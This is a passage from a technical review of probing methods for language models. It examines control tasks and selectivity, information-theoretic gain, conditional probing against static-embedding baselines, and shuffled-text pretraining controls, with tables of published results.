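In the OntoNotes texts that Li and colleagues used, the most common tag covers 12.6 percent of words. If the share is similar in the Penn Treebank, a linear probe on ELMo's first layer scores about 85 points higher than always guessing the most common tag, but its selectivity is only 26 points. Some of the other 59 points come from memorisation, which the control is supposed to remove, and some come from a leak. As with the untrained LSTM, the two are hard to separate.

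The subtraction can also remove too little. In trained word vectors, nouns tend to be near other nouns, so a probe can learn a word's usual tag from its neighbourhood without identifying the exact word. This is still information about the word rather than its context, but it doesn't help the probe predict the random labels, which are assigned without regard to neighbourhood.

### Shuffling true tags within a word type

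A cruder control shuffles each word's true tags among its occurrences. Suppose a word occurs 100 times, 95 times as a noun and 5 times as a verb. After the shuffle, 90.5 percent of its labels are still correct on average (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905).

As in the earlier example with groups of words, the information that survives the shuffle matters more than the agreement. The word still has 95 noun labels and 5 verb labels, so a probe that recognises it and always answers "noun" scores 95 percent on both the true and the shuffled tags. If a word has only one tag, the shuffle leaves its labels unchanged.

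On the Penn Treebank, a control of this kind would score about 90, the same as Zhang and Bowman's most-frequent-tag baseline. ELMo's first layer would score roughly 7 points higher than the control. That difference would be a fair estimate of what context adds to the word, but it would leave out most of the part-of-speech information that ELMo encodes.

Hewitt and Liang's version is better in one respect, because it breaks the link between a word and its usual tag. A probe can then predict the control labels only by learning them word by word, so a weak probe, or one with few training examples, will score low. The within-type shuffle leaks even to a weak probe, because its labels are as easy to learn as the words' ordinary tags.

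### Random labels on a random network

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li and colleagues reason that if this were strictly true, a probe should learn random labels equally well from any representation. To test this on GPT-2, they gave every distinct word in their texts a random label, then probed the pretrained model and a randomly initialized copy using prompting, a perceptron and logistic regression.

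| Method | Random tags, pretrained | Random tags, random copy | Drop | Selectivity, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 | 66.82 | 19.80 |
| Perceptron | 69.58 | 45.71 | 23.87 | 24.43 |
| Logistic regression | 48.75 | 35.76 | 12.99 | 40.81 |

The scores fell sharply for all three methods, though the labels were equally arbitrary for both networks. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

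Hewitt and Liang's scores support the same conclusion, although in their experiment the untrained network gave higher control accuracy than either ELMo layer. This is probably because it ran on ELMo's trained word vectors, which identify words well, while the random copy of GPT-2 had no trained part. Randomising a network can therefore raise or lower the control score, depending on how it affects the information about word identity.

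The original claim is right that the pairing of words with random labels exists only in the probe, since no language model could have learned it beforehand. But the probe must identify the word to use the pairing, and it gets that information from the representation. Hewitt and Liang make this point when they describe how a probe solves the task.

The two checks on probes also disagree about prompting. It was the best of the three methods when Li and colleagues tried the real tags on the random copy, but it is the worst by selectivity. Both checks rank logistic regression above the perceptron. Prompting works through GPT-2's own layers, which may be good at identifying the word in question. If so, its control score of 74.48 reflects good access to the model as much as a capacity to memorise.

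A smaller problem is that guessing the most common label was more accurate for the real tags than for the random ones. The most common real tag covered 12.58 percent of the words and the most common random tag 6.58 percent, so a probe that always guessed the most common label would have a selectivity of 6.0. Prompting on the random copy had a selectivity of 5.48, the highest of the three methods on that network, even though it barely did better than guessing.

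### Objections to the design

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probing needs controls but criticise this one. A control task gives each word type a single label, so "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb, whereas in English its part of speech depends on the sentence. The control therefore removes the ambiguity that makes the real task hard, and the resulting task doesn't much resemble language.

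They point out that a lookup table with no trained parameters is the best possible solution. If a word occurs in the training data, the table returns its label from there, and otherwise it returns the most common label. Its accuracy is

1 − (share of unknown words) × (share of labels that are not the most common)

If 3 percent of test tokens are unknown words and the most common label covers 13 percent, a lookup table that guesses this label for unknown words has a control accuracy of 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4 percent. Choosing probes for low control accuracy therefore means choosing probes that are unlike a lookup table.

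Pimentel and colleagues ask why researchers should want a probe that memorises badly. Learning a language involves memorising words as well as learning general rules, so such a probe may miss real linguistic knowledge. They also dispute an example that Hewitt and Liang use to support selective probes. The perceptron often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, and did so more often than the linear probe. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the perceptron was combining features in a way that misrepresents the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the perceptron is more accurate overall, so a researcher who uses it is less likely to misread what the model encodes.

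These objections reflect a disagreement about what probing measures. Hewitt and Liang ask whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. In their view, probing estimates the mutual information between representation and tag, and a probe can only learn to predict tags from a representation that has information about them. They concede that this leaves out how easily a probe can extract the information, and suggest that future work define ease of extraction properly. Selectivity can be read as an early attempt to do so, though it mixes ease of extraction with word identity.

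### The independence assumption

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend control tasks with a decomposition of the probe's loss. They measure a probe by its average surprise at the correct label instead of by accuracy. Write T for the real tag, C for the control label and R for the representation. H is entropy, the uncertainty about a label before seeing R, and I is mutual information. Then

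surprise at real tags = H(T) − I(T; R) + D

surprise at control labels = H(C) − I(C; R) + D_C

where D and D_C are the amounts by which the two trained probes fall short of the best possible predictor. A low surprise at the real tags can come from an informative representation, which makes I(T; R) large, or from a probe that has learned the task well, which makes D small. Zhu and Rudzicz therefore think that Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy is valid. Subtracting gives

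control − real = [H(C) − H(T)] + I(T; R) − I(C; R) + [D_C − D]

They then assume that the control labels are independent of the representation, so I(C; R) is zero. Since the entropies are fixed, the difference therefore equals the information about the real tags plus a constant and an error from the probes. The error is small if both probes fit their tasks about equally well.

The assumption holds if every token has its own random label. It fails for Hewitt and Liang's control task, where the word determines the label. If R identifies the word, R also determines C, and I(C; R) takes its largest possible value, H(C). Putting that into the formula gives

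control − real = −H(T | R) + [D_C − D]

where H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the tag that remains after seeing the representation. With perfect probes, the bracket disappears and the difference can never be positive, however much the representation encodes about parts of speech.

For English, Pimentel and colleagues estimate that the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, with 0.23 bits of uncertainty left after seeing BERT's vectors. Suppose these estimates are exact and the control labels have the same entropy as the tags. Perfect probes would then extract 3.38 bits more about the tags than about the control labels if the control labels were independent of the vectors, but 0.23 bits less if each word had one fixed control label.

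The difference can therefore be positive only if D_C is larger than D, meaning that the probe falls further short on the random labels than on the real tags. When a representation identifies words well, selectivity measures how much harder it is for a limited probe to learn arbitrary labels than grammatical ones. This fits the ELMo results, where selectivity shrank towards zero as the probes became stronger.

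Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with Pimentel and colleagues' criterion, which replaces the representation instead of the labels. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. These correlations are weak, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the two criteria would select the same probes. Zhu and Rudzicz say that the criteria "highly agree" because the values are similar to the correlations between accuracy-based and surprise-based versions of the same criterion, but those are also weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18.

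### Judging probes and judging representations

Many of these difficulties concern a use of selectivity that was secondary in the original proposal. Hewitt and Liang introduced selectivity to help researchers choose probes and understand how expressive they are, and they describe it as a complement to random baselines. When researchers compare probes on the same representation, every probe has access to the same information about word identity. If two probes score 97.2 and 97.3 on real tags and 71.2 and 92.8 on random ones, the first is usually the sensible choice because its accuracy owes less to a capacity for learning arbitrary labels.

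Prompting shows that even this use has limits, because methods can differ in how well they access the word's identity inside a model. The comparison is more reliable for two ordinary probes that take the same vector as input.

Comparing two representations with one probe is riskier because higher selectivity may come from better encoding of the target or worse encoding of word identity. Selectivity alone does not distinguish between these causes. Reporting both accuracies lets readers see where a change came from, as with the 0.6- and 6.0-point differences between ELMo's layers.

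### Control tasks in 2025 and 2026

In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) use selectivity to rank models. They call it "a more reliable measure of model knowledge than raw probe accuracies", partly because random networks may contain information that a probe can exploit. They compare seven language models on six languages, using a perceptron with 50 hidden units as the probe.

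Their results for Igbo show the risk. For named entities, such as people and places, they subtracted the score of a randomly re-initialised copy of each model instead of using a control task. The table gives the best layer of each of the six models on both measures.

| Model | Igbo in its training | Part-of-speech selectivity | Named-entity gain over random copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-base | No | 5.98 | 37.79 |
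| AfroXLMR-base | Yes | 4.22 | 50.55 |
| XLM-R-large | No | 3.29 | 45.03 |
| AfroXLMR-large | Yes | 7.62 | 55.20 |
| AfroLM | Yes | 3.37 | 46.33 |
| AfriBERTa | Yes | −0.82 | 53.78 |

AfriBERTa's training data included Igbo, yet even in its best layer the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones. XLM-R-base had no Igbo in its training data but has the second-highest selectivity in the table. On named entities, AfriBERTa comes second and XLM-R-base last. Aduah and Meyer attribute the low selectivities for Igbo to the small share of related languages in the models' training data. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why XLM-R-base has higher selectivity than three models trained on Igbo. Models trained on Igbo may also identify Igbo words better, which would raise their control scores. This remains a conjecture, because the selectivity and named-entity results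 concern different tasks and the large models rank in the expected order. Comparing the models' control accuracies would test it.

Other recent work describes the control without tying labels to word types. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a control task as one that gives inputs random labels, so that the activations have no real connection to what the probe predicts. They take high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, and recommend reporting control-task baselines. When selectivity is low, they say, researchers cannot tell what the probe has used. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), a study of word meaning in language models, says only that each control label is "not genuine but randomly sampled". It concludes from lower control accuracy on all five of its tasks that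 its probes are highly selective.

The omission matters because drawing labels separately for each example creates a different control. A probe cannot predict these labels on new data, however much it can memorise, so its control accuracy stays at chance and "selectivity" only measures how far its accuracy on the real task exceeds chance. High selectivity on this control is therefore little evidence about memorisation.

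*Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes models that process images and text, seems to be a case of this. It assigns each multiple-choice question a fixed random answer from A to D and attributes any control accuracy above chance to the probe's capacity. It reports selectivity above 25 points where the model produces its answer and below 10 points at an intermediate position. It scores the probes by cross-validation, training on part of the data and testing on the rest. If each question falls in only one part, the probe is never trained on the random answer to a test question, and the control should score 25 percent for any probe. The selectivities would then still show how far the probes score above chance, but not whether the probes could have memorised their answers.

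*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports scores for a control that carries almost no target signal beyond position in the sequence. The paper probes networks that track a changing state through a sequence, such as whether a running count is odd or even. Its control swaps whole series of labels between sequences, and the paper compares the result with a baseline that uses only position. On the odd-or-even task, the baseline scores 0.5000 and the average control scores lie between 0.4980 and 0.5020. On a nested-bracket task, the baseline scores 0.2423 and the control scores lie between 0.2415 and 0.2432. Probes trained on the real labels score at least 0.9997 on both tasks. Subtracting the control score removes essentially none of the effect beyond what position explains. The paper calls this check selectivity, following Hewitt and Liang, although its control, unlike theirs, does not assign a fixed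 label to each type of input.

Using a linear probe does not rule out memorisation. Linear probes were the most selective in Hewitt and Liang's ELMo experiments, but the linear probe still predicted 71.2 percent of the random tags, and Hewitt and Liang note that linear probes have a significant capacity for memorisation. Some researchers nevertheless rely on linear probes to rule it out. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, argues that control tasks do not apply to its setting and that a single linear layer has the lowest possible capacity for memorising. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) cite Hewitt and Liang to support the claim that linear probes are simple enough to read a state instead of learning the task.

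Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, apply the original design to models during training. They follow 12 properties through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia language models and define a property's decodability as its selectivity. They also subtract a control from their main measure, Concept Energy, which measures how strongly the model's training loss responds to changes along the directions a probe uses. They do this because a network's support for memorising labels changes as it trains, and they want to exclude that change from the curves.

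Subtracting the control score from the real score does exclude accuracy that comes from word identity, but the resulting selectivity can rise either because the real score rises or because the control score falls. It can also stay flat while a model gets better at encoding both the property and word identity. Wang and colleagues rightly compare their selectivity results with raw probe scores in an appendix.

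The control is also much stricter for some properties than for others. A token's frequency in a large text collection is a fixed number for each token type, so a probe can predict it by identifying the token and recalling a memorised number. The control task differs only in that the numbers are arbitrary. For properties of three-token sequences, the control assigns a random value to each distinct triple. Many triples in new text will not have occurred in the probe's training data, so memorising helps far less and the control score cannot rise as high. Selectivities for the two kinds of property are therefore not on the same scale, even though they are calculated with the same formula.

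## Static word embeddings as a baseline: subtracting or conditioning

A static word embedding is a vector that depends only on the word type, so "record" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb. Researchers use static embeddings as a baseline to measure what a language model gets from context, and they expect this baseline to carry some information about the target. Hewitt and colleagues probed RoBERTa, a language model with an input layer of word vectors and twelve contextual layers above it. A linear probe correctly predicted the part of speech for 90.8 percent of words from the input layer alone and for 97.6 percent from the best contextual layer.

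The 6.8-point difference equals what the contextual layer adds to the word vectors only if the layer keeps all the useful information in them. Otherwise it is the net of what the layer added and what it lost, like the gap between a trained network and an untrained one.

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues describe a case in which the difference is exactly what the representation adds. A *control function* c takes a representation R and returns a reduced version of it. Theirs has two steps: it works out the word type from the contextual vector, then looks up that type's vector in a fixed table. The first step is possible in principle because a network practically never produces exactly the same vector for two different words in context. The *gain* is the information about the tag T that the reduction removes:

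G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 perceptron probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. One lookup table contained pre-trained fastText vectors, and the other contained randomly initialized vectors that they trained along with the probe. The results table shows six of the languages, with values in bits. Some gains differ in the last digit from what subtracting the listed values gives, because of rounding.

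| Language | Tag entropy | Uncertainty left after BERT | Uncertainty left after fastText | Gain over fastText | Gain over trained table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.52 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.99 |

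BERT's gain over fastText was positive in only five of the eleven languages, and the largest gain was 0.27 bits, in Korean. Pimentel and colleagues also tried dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. For these labels the gain was positive in every language, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English.

They conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probing task, because most words are unambiguous. This is reasonable for studying context. But the English probes extracted 3.38 bits about the tag from BERT and 3.22 from fastText, so subtracting the fastText figure removes 95 percent of the information extracted from BERT. The remaining gain of 0.16 bits is not evidence that BERT encodes parts of speech weakly.

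### Why the true gain is never negative

Let B be any baseline. One can count the information that R and B jointly give about T in either order, which is the chain rule:

I(T; R, B) = I(T; R) + I(T; B | R) = I(T; B) + I(T; R | B)

Here I(T; R | B) is the information that R adds for someone who already knows B. Rearranging gives

I(T; R) − I(T; B) = I(T; R | B) − I(T; B | R)

The subtraction equals the information about the target T that the representation R adds to the baseline B, minus the information that B adds to R. If B is a control function c(R), then R determines B, so the second term is zero. The gain is then I(T; R | c(R)), which cannot be negative.

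The negative numbers in the table must then be estimation errors. As in Zhu and Rudzicz's decomposition, the amounts by which the two probes fall short of the best possible predictor enter with opposite signs:

estimated gain = true gain − shortfall on R + shortfall on c(R)

For Turkish, the probe on BERT must have fallen short by at least 0.13 bits more than the probe on fastText.

The two lookup tables show how large these errors can get. If each table gives every word type its own vector, both contain the same Shannon information about the tag, and the true gains over them are equal. But for Tamil the estimated gains are −0.11 and 0.99. Pimentel and colleagues had only 6,329 Tamil tokens for training, so many of the test words would have been absent from the training data, and the trained table had no useful vectors for them. The probe got 64 percent of the Tamil tags right with the trained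 table and 89 percent with fastText.

Perfect probes would remove the errors, but they would also make the gain useless for comparing networks. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the gain would then equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word, which depends on the language rather than the network.

### Baselines that the representation does not determine

The fastText table counts as a control function only in principle. No probe could reconstruct it from BERT's vectors after seeing a few thousand Tamil tokens. For the limited probes that researchers actually use, the relevant quantity is usable information, and the same rearrangement holds for it:

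I_V(R → T) − I_V(B → T) = I_V(R → T | B) − I_V(B → T | R)

But the last term no longer has to be zero when B is a function of R, because the probe family V may be unable to compute that function. Separately trained embeddings, for example, carry information about words from their own training text, and the subtraction lowers the representation's score by whatever part of that information the probe cannot extract from the representation.

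Some baselines contain information that the probed representation lacks. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static vectors to test claims that language models contain something like maps and timelines. The average of the word vectors in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.50 to 0.59. Probes on the language model Llama-2 had reached 0.88 to 0.91. Barenholtz then used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which matched the language models Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on the year in which historical figures died.

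The language models saw only a name, whereas Barenholtz matched the historical figures to their articles by database identifier. When two people share a name, the article vector therefore belongs to the right person, but the model's activations can't be used to tell which person is meant. I(T; B | R) is then positive for any probe.

A tie such as the one on coordinates also has two possible explanations. The activations and the article vectors may contain the same information, or each may contain an equal amount that the other lacks. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding alone cannot distinguish a representation of a property from fixed associations between words. The results support this, since probes perform well on static vectors alone. They do not show that the activations add nothing to those associations. Testing that would require a probe given both the activations and the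 static vectors.

### An example with 100 tokens

Suppose a probe on the baseline gets 90 of 100 tokens right, and a probe on the representation gets 60 right, including 8 of the 10 that the baseline probe misses.

| | Representation right | Representation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 52 | 38 |
| Baseline wrong | 8 | 2 |

Subtracting the baseline's 90 correct tokens from the representation's 60 gives −30. The 52 tokens that both get right cancel out, leaving the 8 that only the representation gets right minus the 38 that only the baseline gets right. Because the 38 outweigh the 8, a researcher who reports only −30 hides the representation's advantage on those 8 tokens.

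A probe given both vectors gets 98 tokens right, 8 more than the baseline, if the vectors indicate which of them to use for each token. This is a strong condition. If nothing in the vectors indicates when the baseline is wrong, the probe does best by always following the baseline, and it gains nothing. The gain can also exceed 8 if the baseline and the representation each contain half the information needed to get one of the remaining two tokens right.

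*Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt's blog post on his group's method, describes a hypothetical representation that encodes only the part-of-speech tags a word's identity doesn't settle. The representation is a vector of zeros for every word that has its usual tag, so a probe can detect when to use it. In a sentence that uses "record" as both a noun and a verb, the baseline gets 75 percent of the tags right and the representation gets 25 percent. Subtraction gives −50 points, while a probe with both inputs gains 25 points over the baseline. Even a linear probe can do this by putting large weights on the representation, which override the baseline when the vector is not zero and have no effect when it is.

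### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues turned this into a procedure, which they call *conditional probing*:

1. For each token, join the baseline vector and the representation into one long vector, and train a probe on it.
2. Train another probe of the same kind on the baseline joined to a string of zeros as long as the representation. The zeros keep the input the same size and carry no information.
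3. Score both probes on new data and subtract the score with the zeros from the score with the representation.

If the score is the average log-probability of the right label, the result estimates I_V(R → T | B). The only change from ordinary subtraction is that the probe on the representation also gets the baseline, so the result doesn't fall when the representation lacks information the baseline already has. Hewitt and colleagues note that Pimentel and colleagues defined their gain as a conditional information but estimated it by ordinary subtraction, with one probe on each input.

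Conditional usable information cannot be negative if the probe family can ignore an input. A probe given both the baseline and the representation can then set its weights on the representation to zero and do as well as a probe given the baseline and a blank. A perceptron with a frozen, random first layer cannot ignore an input, because that layer mixes the inputs before any trained weights are applied.

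A probe given both the baseline and the representation can ignore the baseline, so conditioning should never give less than subtraction. With real probes it occasionally does, presumably because a probe with more inputs is harder to fit. For sentiment in ELMo's first contextual layer, Hewitt and colleagues report 0.18 bits by subtraction and 0.17 by conditioning.

### What conditioning changed across layers

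Hewitt and colleagues used the input layer as the baseline for every contextual layer. These values for parts of speech in RoBERTa, in bits, follow from their published entropies.

| Layer | Subtraction | Conditioning | What the input layer adds to this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.021 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.045 |

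Subtraction shows part-of-speech information peaking around layer 4 and falling by a fifth by layer 12, whereas conditioning shows a drop of about 3 percent. The results differ because the upper layers lose information that was already in the input layer but keep nearly all of what context added, as the last column shows.

Subtraction could not have revealed this, because it takes the same baseline score away from every layer, which lowers the curve without changing its shape. If words are harder to decode from the upper layers, the part-of-speech curve drops there with or without the subtraction. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the identity of the input token is easy to decode from the earliest layers of large language models, then becomes harder to decode, somewhat easier again in later layers, and harder again near the end. Layer curves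 for any property that depends heavily on the word may well show some of the same rises and falls.

Conditioning also partly answers a conjecture of Hewitt and Liang, who suspected that ELMo's first layer beats its second on parts of speech because words are easier to identify there. The gap between the layers was 0.04 bits by subtraction (0.20 against 0.16) and 0.02 bits by conditioning (0.22 against 0.20). Word identity therefore seems to explain about half of the gap, but this estimate is rough because the figures are rounded to two decimals.

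The choice mattered less for other properties. The drop in dependency-label information from RoBERTa's best layer to its last shrank from 0.119 to 0.089 bits. The trends across layers stayed the same for named entities and sentiment. These properties depend less on the individual word, so the baseline holds less information about them for the upper layers to lose.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a preprint on how to read probe scores, compares the two methods on a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The baseline records which player placed a disc on each square, but not the flips that later change a disc's color. When the probe had to label discs as black or white, the baseline got 76.8 percent of squares right, the representation 74.5 and both together 76.7. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player to move, the figures were 80.8,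 98.6 and 98.9. By both methods, the representation adds nothing to the baseline for absolute colors and about 18 points for relative ones.

### Limits of conditioning

Conditional probing measures what a representation adds to the baseline, so a layer that only copied the baseline would score zero. RoBERTa's input layer scores zero when conditioned on itself, even though a probe can predict nine tenths of the tags from it. A low conditional score therefore does not mean that the layer lacks the property, and the raw score and the floor are still needed to determine whether it does.

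*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) examines what models encode about the spelling of words. Linear probes could read a word's character properties largely from its token embedding, and this changed little with model size. When the model had to answer a question about the property, a further signal appeared in late layers at the answer position, and this signal grew with model size. The paper recommends that researchers report what the word alone reveals before they interpret a probe's success at the answer position as evidence of hidden knowledge.

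A representation can also get a positive conditional score when it carries no information about the target by itself. Suppose the baseline contains the target plus some noise, and the representation contains only the noise. A linear probe with both inputs can subtract the noise and recover the target exactly. The representation helps the probe even though it doesn't encode the target.

The result also depends on the probe family. A richer family lowers the cross-entropy of both the probe on the static embedding alone and the probe that also receives the representation, so the difference between them can go up or down. A linear probe adds the contributions of the embedding and the representation, so it cannot change the effect of one depending on the other. If a representation shows that a word is used unusually in its context, but its other features mean different things for different words,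 a linear probe may miss most of what the representation adds.

Conditional gains can also mislead when compared between datasets, as Garg shows with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. The probe predicts the studies' total precision, which depends on their reported sampling variances and on how much their true effects differ. The baseline is the sampling variances. On new data in which sampling noise dominated, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the most that a linear decoder could add to the baseline from the full input fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The representation captured about 95 percent of the available gain on both datasets, so the drop did not mean that it had become half as informative.

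## Language models trained on shuffled text

A static embedding leaves out a word's context altogether, whereas a control for word order alone should keep the words of each sentence together and remove only their order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained language models on shuffled sentences as such a control. These models did almost as well as a normally trained one, which suggested that word order matters little in pretraining, but the shuffled text still contained some of the original order.

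### A 3.3-point gap

Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, which learns by predicting hidden words, on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. Their shuffle moved every word to a random new position within its sentence. In other versions, they kept runs of two, three or four words together and shuffled the runs.

They also trained three models with less information about word order. The first was trained on text made by drawing words one at a time from the whole corpus, which destroys both word order and any link between words in the same sentence. The second was trained on text whose words were shuffled within blocks of up to 512 tokens, each covering several sentences. The third was trained on normal text but had no position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's position, so RoBERTa processed its input as an unordered collection of words.

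They then fine-tuned each model, training it further on labeled examples in normal word order. They tested the models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but differ in word order. The table averages their published accuracies over PAWS and seven GLUE scores. It omits CoLA, a GLUE task on grammaticality, because results on that task varied widely between runs.

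| Pretraining | Points below the normal model |
|---|---|
| Runs of four words shuffled | 1.3 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 3.3 |
| Words shuffled within blocks of up to 512 tokens | 9.6 |
| Words drawn from the whole corpus | 18.0 |
| Normal text, no position embeddings | 18.2 |
| No pretraining | 21.1 |

Pretraining on shuffled sentences gives about 85 percent of the benefit of normal pretraining. Sinha and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa's success comes largely from learning which words occur together, and most likely not from discovering syntax. They suggest that the 3.3-point gap may be small because the tasks don't need word order, or because the models learn the order they need during fine-tuning. Both explanations treat the gap as a measure of what natural word order adds to pretraining. That is correct only if the shuffled text had no usable order.

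### Probing for the original order

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, checked this on the same models. They trained a linear probe to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using the words' final-layer vectors. They held out two positions to see whether the probe could extrapolate. They also trained a second linear probe to predict a word's position in the sentence, and tested it only on words absent from its training data.

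| Model | Which word came first, 2,000 training examples | Same, 10,000 examples | Position (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.5 | 80.4 | 0.68 |
| Word-shuffled | 66.0 | 71.8 | 0.60 |
| No position embeddings | 50.4 | 50.2 | 0.03 |

Guessing gives 50 percent on the first task. With 2,000 examples, the normal model scores 31.5 points above chance and the shuffled model scores 16 points above it, so subtracting the shuffled model's score removes about half of the normal model's gain over chance. With 10,000 examples, the subtraction removes 72 percent of the gain. For position, it removes 88 percent of the R².

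These scores don't show how much order the shuffled model learned from its training text. The probed sentences were in normal order and the position embeddings give the network each token's position, so some of the signal could pass straight through, as it does in an untrained network. Comparing the shuffled model with the one without position embeddings can't rule this out, because the latter doesn't receive that input. A fairer comparison would use a model that has position embeddings but was trained on text with no order.

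Ravishankar and colleagues also examined the position embeddings, which are learned in pretraining. In the word-shuffled model, the embeddings of nearby positions were related in a regular way that depended on the distance between them. The model could not have learned these distances from text in completely random order.

### How order survives the shuffle

Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before RoBERTa's tokenizer split the less common ones into subwords. If the tokenizer splits "suitcase" into "suit" and "case", the pieces are still adjacent and in the right order in the shuffled text. The model can learn from such words that the next position often holds the best clue to a hidden token, and it can apply this to whole words when it later processes normal sentences.

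Ravishankar and colleagues trained much smaller versions of RoBERTa on 100,000 sentences from books. When they shuffled the words before splitting them into subwords, the correlations between position embeddings had the same banded pattern as in the full-sized models. When they shuffled the subwords after the split, the bands disappeared, though some regularity remained.

Part of what remained may come from neighbors that stay together by accident. A sentence of n different words has n! possible orders. To count the orders that keep a given pair of neighbors together and in sequence, treat the pair as one word, which leaves (n − 1)! orders. Under a uniform shuffle, the pair therefore survives with probability

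(n − 1)! / n! = 1/n

When the words of an n-word sentence are shuffled at random, on average just under one of its n − 1 adjacent word pairs stays together in the original order, whatever the sentence's length. That is 20 percent of the pairs in a five-word sentence but 4 percent in a 25-word sentence.

Sinha and colleagues require every word to change position, which makes the shuffled order of very short sentences even more predictable. "Dogs chase cats" can only become "chase cats dogs" or "cats dogs chase", and each keeps one of the two original word pairs. A two-word sentence is always reversed, so its original order is fully predictable. In their appendix, they acknowledge that they did not control for adjacent words that stay together after shuffling, and they report an overlap score (BLEU-2) of 0.49 between the shuffled and original text.

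Shuffling subwords instead of words makes it rarer for parts of the original order to survive by chance, because a sentence has more subwords than words. Some order can still survive, and shuffling subwords doesn't remove the link between word choice and sentence length. Only long sentences have a fortieth position, and they tend to come from different kinds of text, with different vocabulary. Even after thorough shuffling, later positions will therefore hold words typical of long sentences.

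Ravishankar and colleagues tested this link by removing it and then restoring it. They shuffled subwords across the whole corpus while keeping the original sentence lengths, and the correlations between positions vanished. When they then drew words at random, mostly from one half of the vocabulary for short sentences and mostly from the other half for long ones, the correlations returned. This information is coarse because it relates positions to one another but doesn't indicate which word should follow which.

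| What is shuffled | Pieces of a word stay in order | Neighbors survive by accident | Words depend on sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words within a sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subwords within a sentence | No | Less often | Yes |
| Subwords across the corpus | No | No more than in random text | No |

The full-sized model trained on text drawn from the whole corpus does not quite belong in the last row, because Sinha and colleagues drew whole words and kept each named entity intact. The parts of words and names were therefore still in order.

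They tested another possible leak themselves. Their code had used the same random seed for every sentence, so it could have rearranged all sentences of a given length in the same way, and a model might have learned to undo that rearrangement. They retrained the word-shuffled model with varying seeds. Accuracy went from 68.5 to 68.4 on RTE, a textual inference task, and from 89.7 to 92.0 on PAWS. If the model had been relying on the fixed rearrangements, its scores should have dropped.

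Only a corpus-wide shuffle prevents all the leaks, but it also destroys information about which words occur together, which the control should share with normal text. Subtracting its score would attribute everything the model learns from that information to word order. For these tasks, the 3.3-point gap therefore probably understates what word order contributes to pretraining, and the 18-point gap overstates it.

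### Leaky control or undemanding tasks

Even a control with no leak would give a small gap on tasks that need little word order. Sinha and colleagues tested for this by also shuffling the fine-tuning examples and evaluating on normal text. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP, the task with pairs of questions, and on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, so these two tasks evidently need little word order. It fell noticeably on the other tasks, especially CoLA, RTE and PAWS.

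Ravishankar and colleagues instead tested the same models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles filtered to remove superficial cues.

| Task | Normal | Word-shuffled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 12.4 |
| Winograd schemas (pronouns) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 10.6 |
| CommitmentBank (is a clause asserted as true?) | 88.2 | 79.7 | 8.5 |
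| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 7.2 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 5.2 |
| Words in Context (word senses) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 4.4 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 1.9 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 1.6 |

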